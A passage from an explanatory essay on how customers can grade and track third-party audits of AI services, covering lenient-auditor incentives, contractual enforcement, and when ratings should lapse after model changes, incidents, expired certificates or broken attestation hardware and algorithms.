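Ratings can do harm if customers trust them more than they should. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl, an AI policy researcher, compares AI auditors with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their packages of loans, and a bank that expected a poor rating could go to a more compliant agency. Scholl argues that the agencies had little reason to be stricter, because strictness would have lost them business at once, while any penalty for leniency would come years later and would never threaten their survival. He expects a market of AI auditors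 to favour speed and low cost in the same way.

In the probability example, a customer who mistakes a rubber-stamp audit for a thorough one will be 76% confident when the evidence supports only 53%. If the allegations against Delve are true, many customers of its clients made this mistake.

Hardware proof partly solves the problem of providers shopping around for lenient auditors, because the customer's own software can check a signature. But some parts of a claim can only be examined by an auditor, and for those the customer has to grade the auditor as well as the report. The question about who controls the auditor is meant to ensure that they do. A rating that shows only one letter or badge would hide the auditor's grade.

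Even an accurate rating has no effect unless someone acts on it. Bogen says outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly built assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A customer can give its own rating some force by tying it to the contract, for example with a right to leave without penalty if the lowest grade falls and the provider doesn't restore it within 60 days.

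### When a rating lapses

A rating describes a service at a particular time. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing*, STAR listings expire unless the provider renews them. Providers in the alliance's general cloud programme update their self-assessments once a year, but an AI service can change a lot in that time. If the chance of an important change is 3% each month, an audit finding has only a 69% chance (0.97^12) of still being accurate after twelve months.

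Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when their assumptions fail. They would tie each certificate to conditions such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. After a material change, the certificate would carry a warning or drop to a lower level until an auditor had reviewed the change. They propose checking slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring settings automatically. Nobody has yet agreed how large a change must be to count as material, and a rule triggered by every small update would leave a provider without a rating most of the time.

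Until such certificates exist, the customer has to keep its own list of events.

When a provider switches to a new model, any rating based on tests of the old one no longer applies. The switch may not affect sub-claim (a) if the same software runs the new model on the same machines. If the attestation includes a hash of the weights, the customer's software will detect the change even if the provider doesn't announce it.

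A configuration change, such as a new search tool or longer storage of prompts, can suddenly invalidate sub-claims (b) and (d). If the measurement doesn't cover the changed setting, the customer depends on the notice its contract requires.

After an incident, the customer should lower the grade of every sub-claim that the incident contradicts and wait for an outside explanation of the cause. For example, if an intruder reads prompts through a support engineer's account, (d) should stay at 0 until an auditor has tested the repair, because the provider's statement that it has fixed the problem is a self-report.

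An expired certificate or an audit report that ends before the period in question can't support claims about security after its end date. A bridge letter may explain the gap but shouldn't raise the rating. The same applies if an auditor withdraws its opinion or loses its licence.

A newly broken chip requires the fastest response. When researchers publish a way to forge attestations on a processor, (a), (b) and (e) lose their hardware support on the same day, because each depends on that chip's signature. The customer should set its software to refuse the chip and downgrade all three claims until the provider moves the service to other machines or an update restores the protection. If the attack needs physical access, the customer may keep a higher grade for machines in a data centre with good evidence for (c).

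A broken cryptographic algorithm could do more damage than a broken chip, because several manufacturers may use the same algorithm. Brundage and colleagues list unknown flaws in well-studied algorithms among the few things that even an AAL-4 audit could not detect. According to CNA, US officials and the accord's signatories reiterated on 3 December 2026 that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography pose no immediate and widespread threat. That gives customers no reason to withdraw ratings now, but they should record which algorithm signs each attestation. If someone breaks one, they can then tell within hours which services to stop using.
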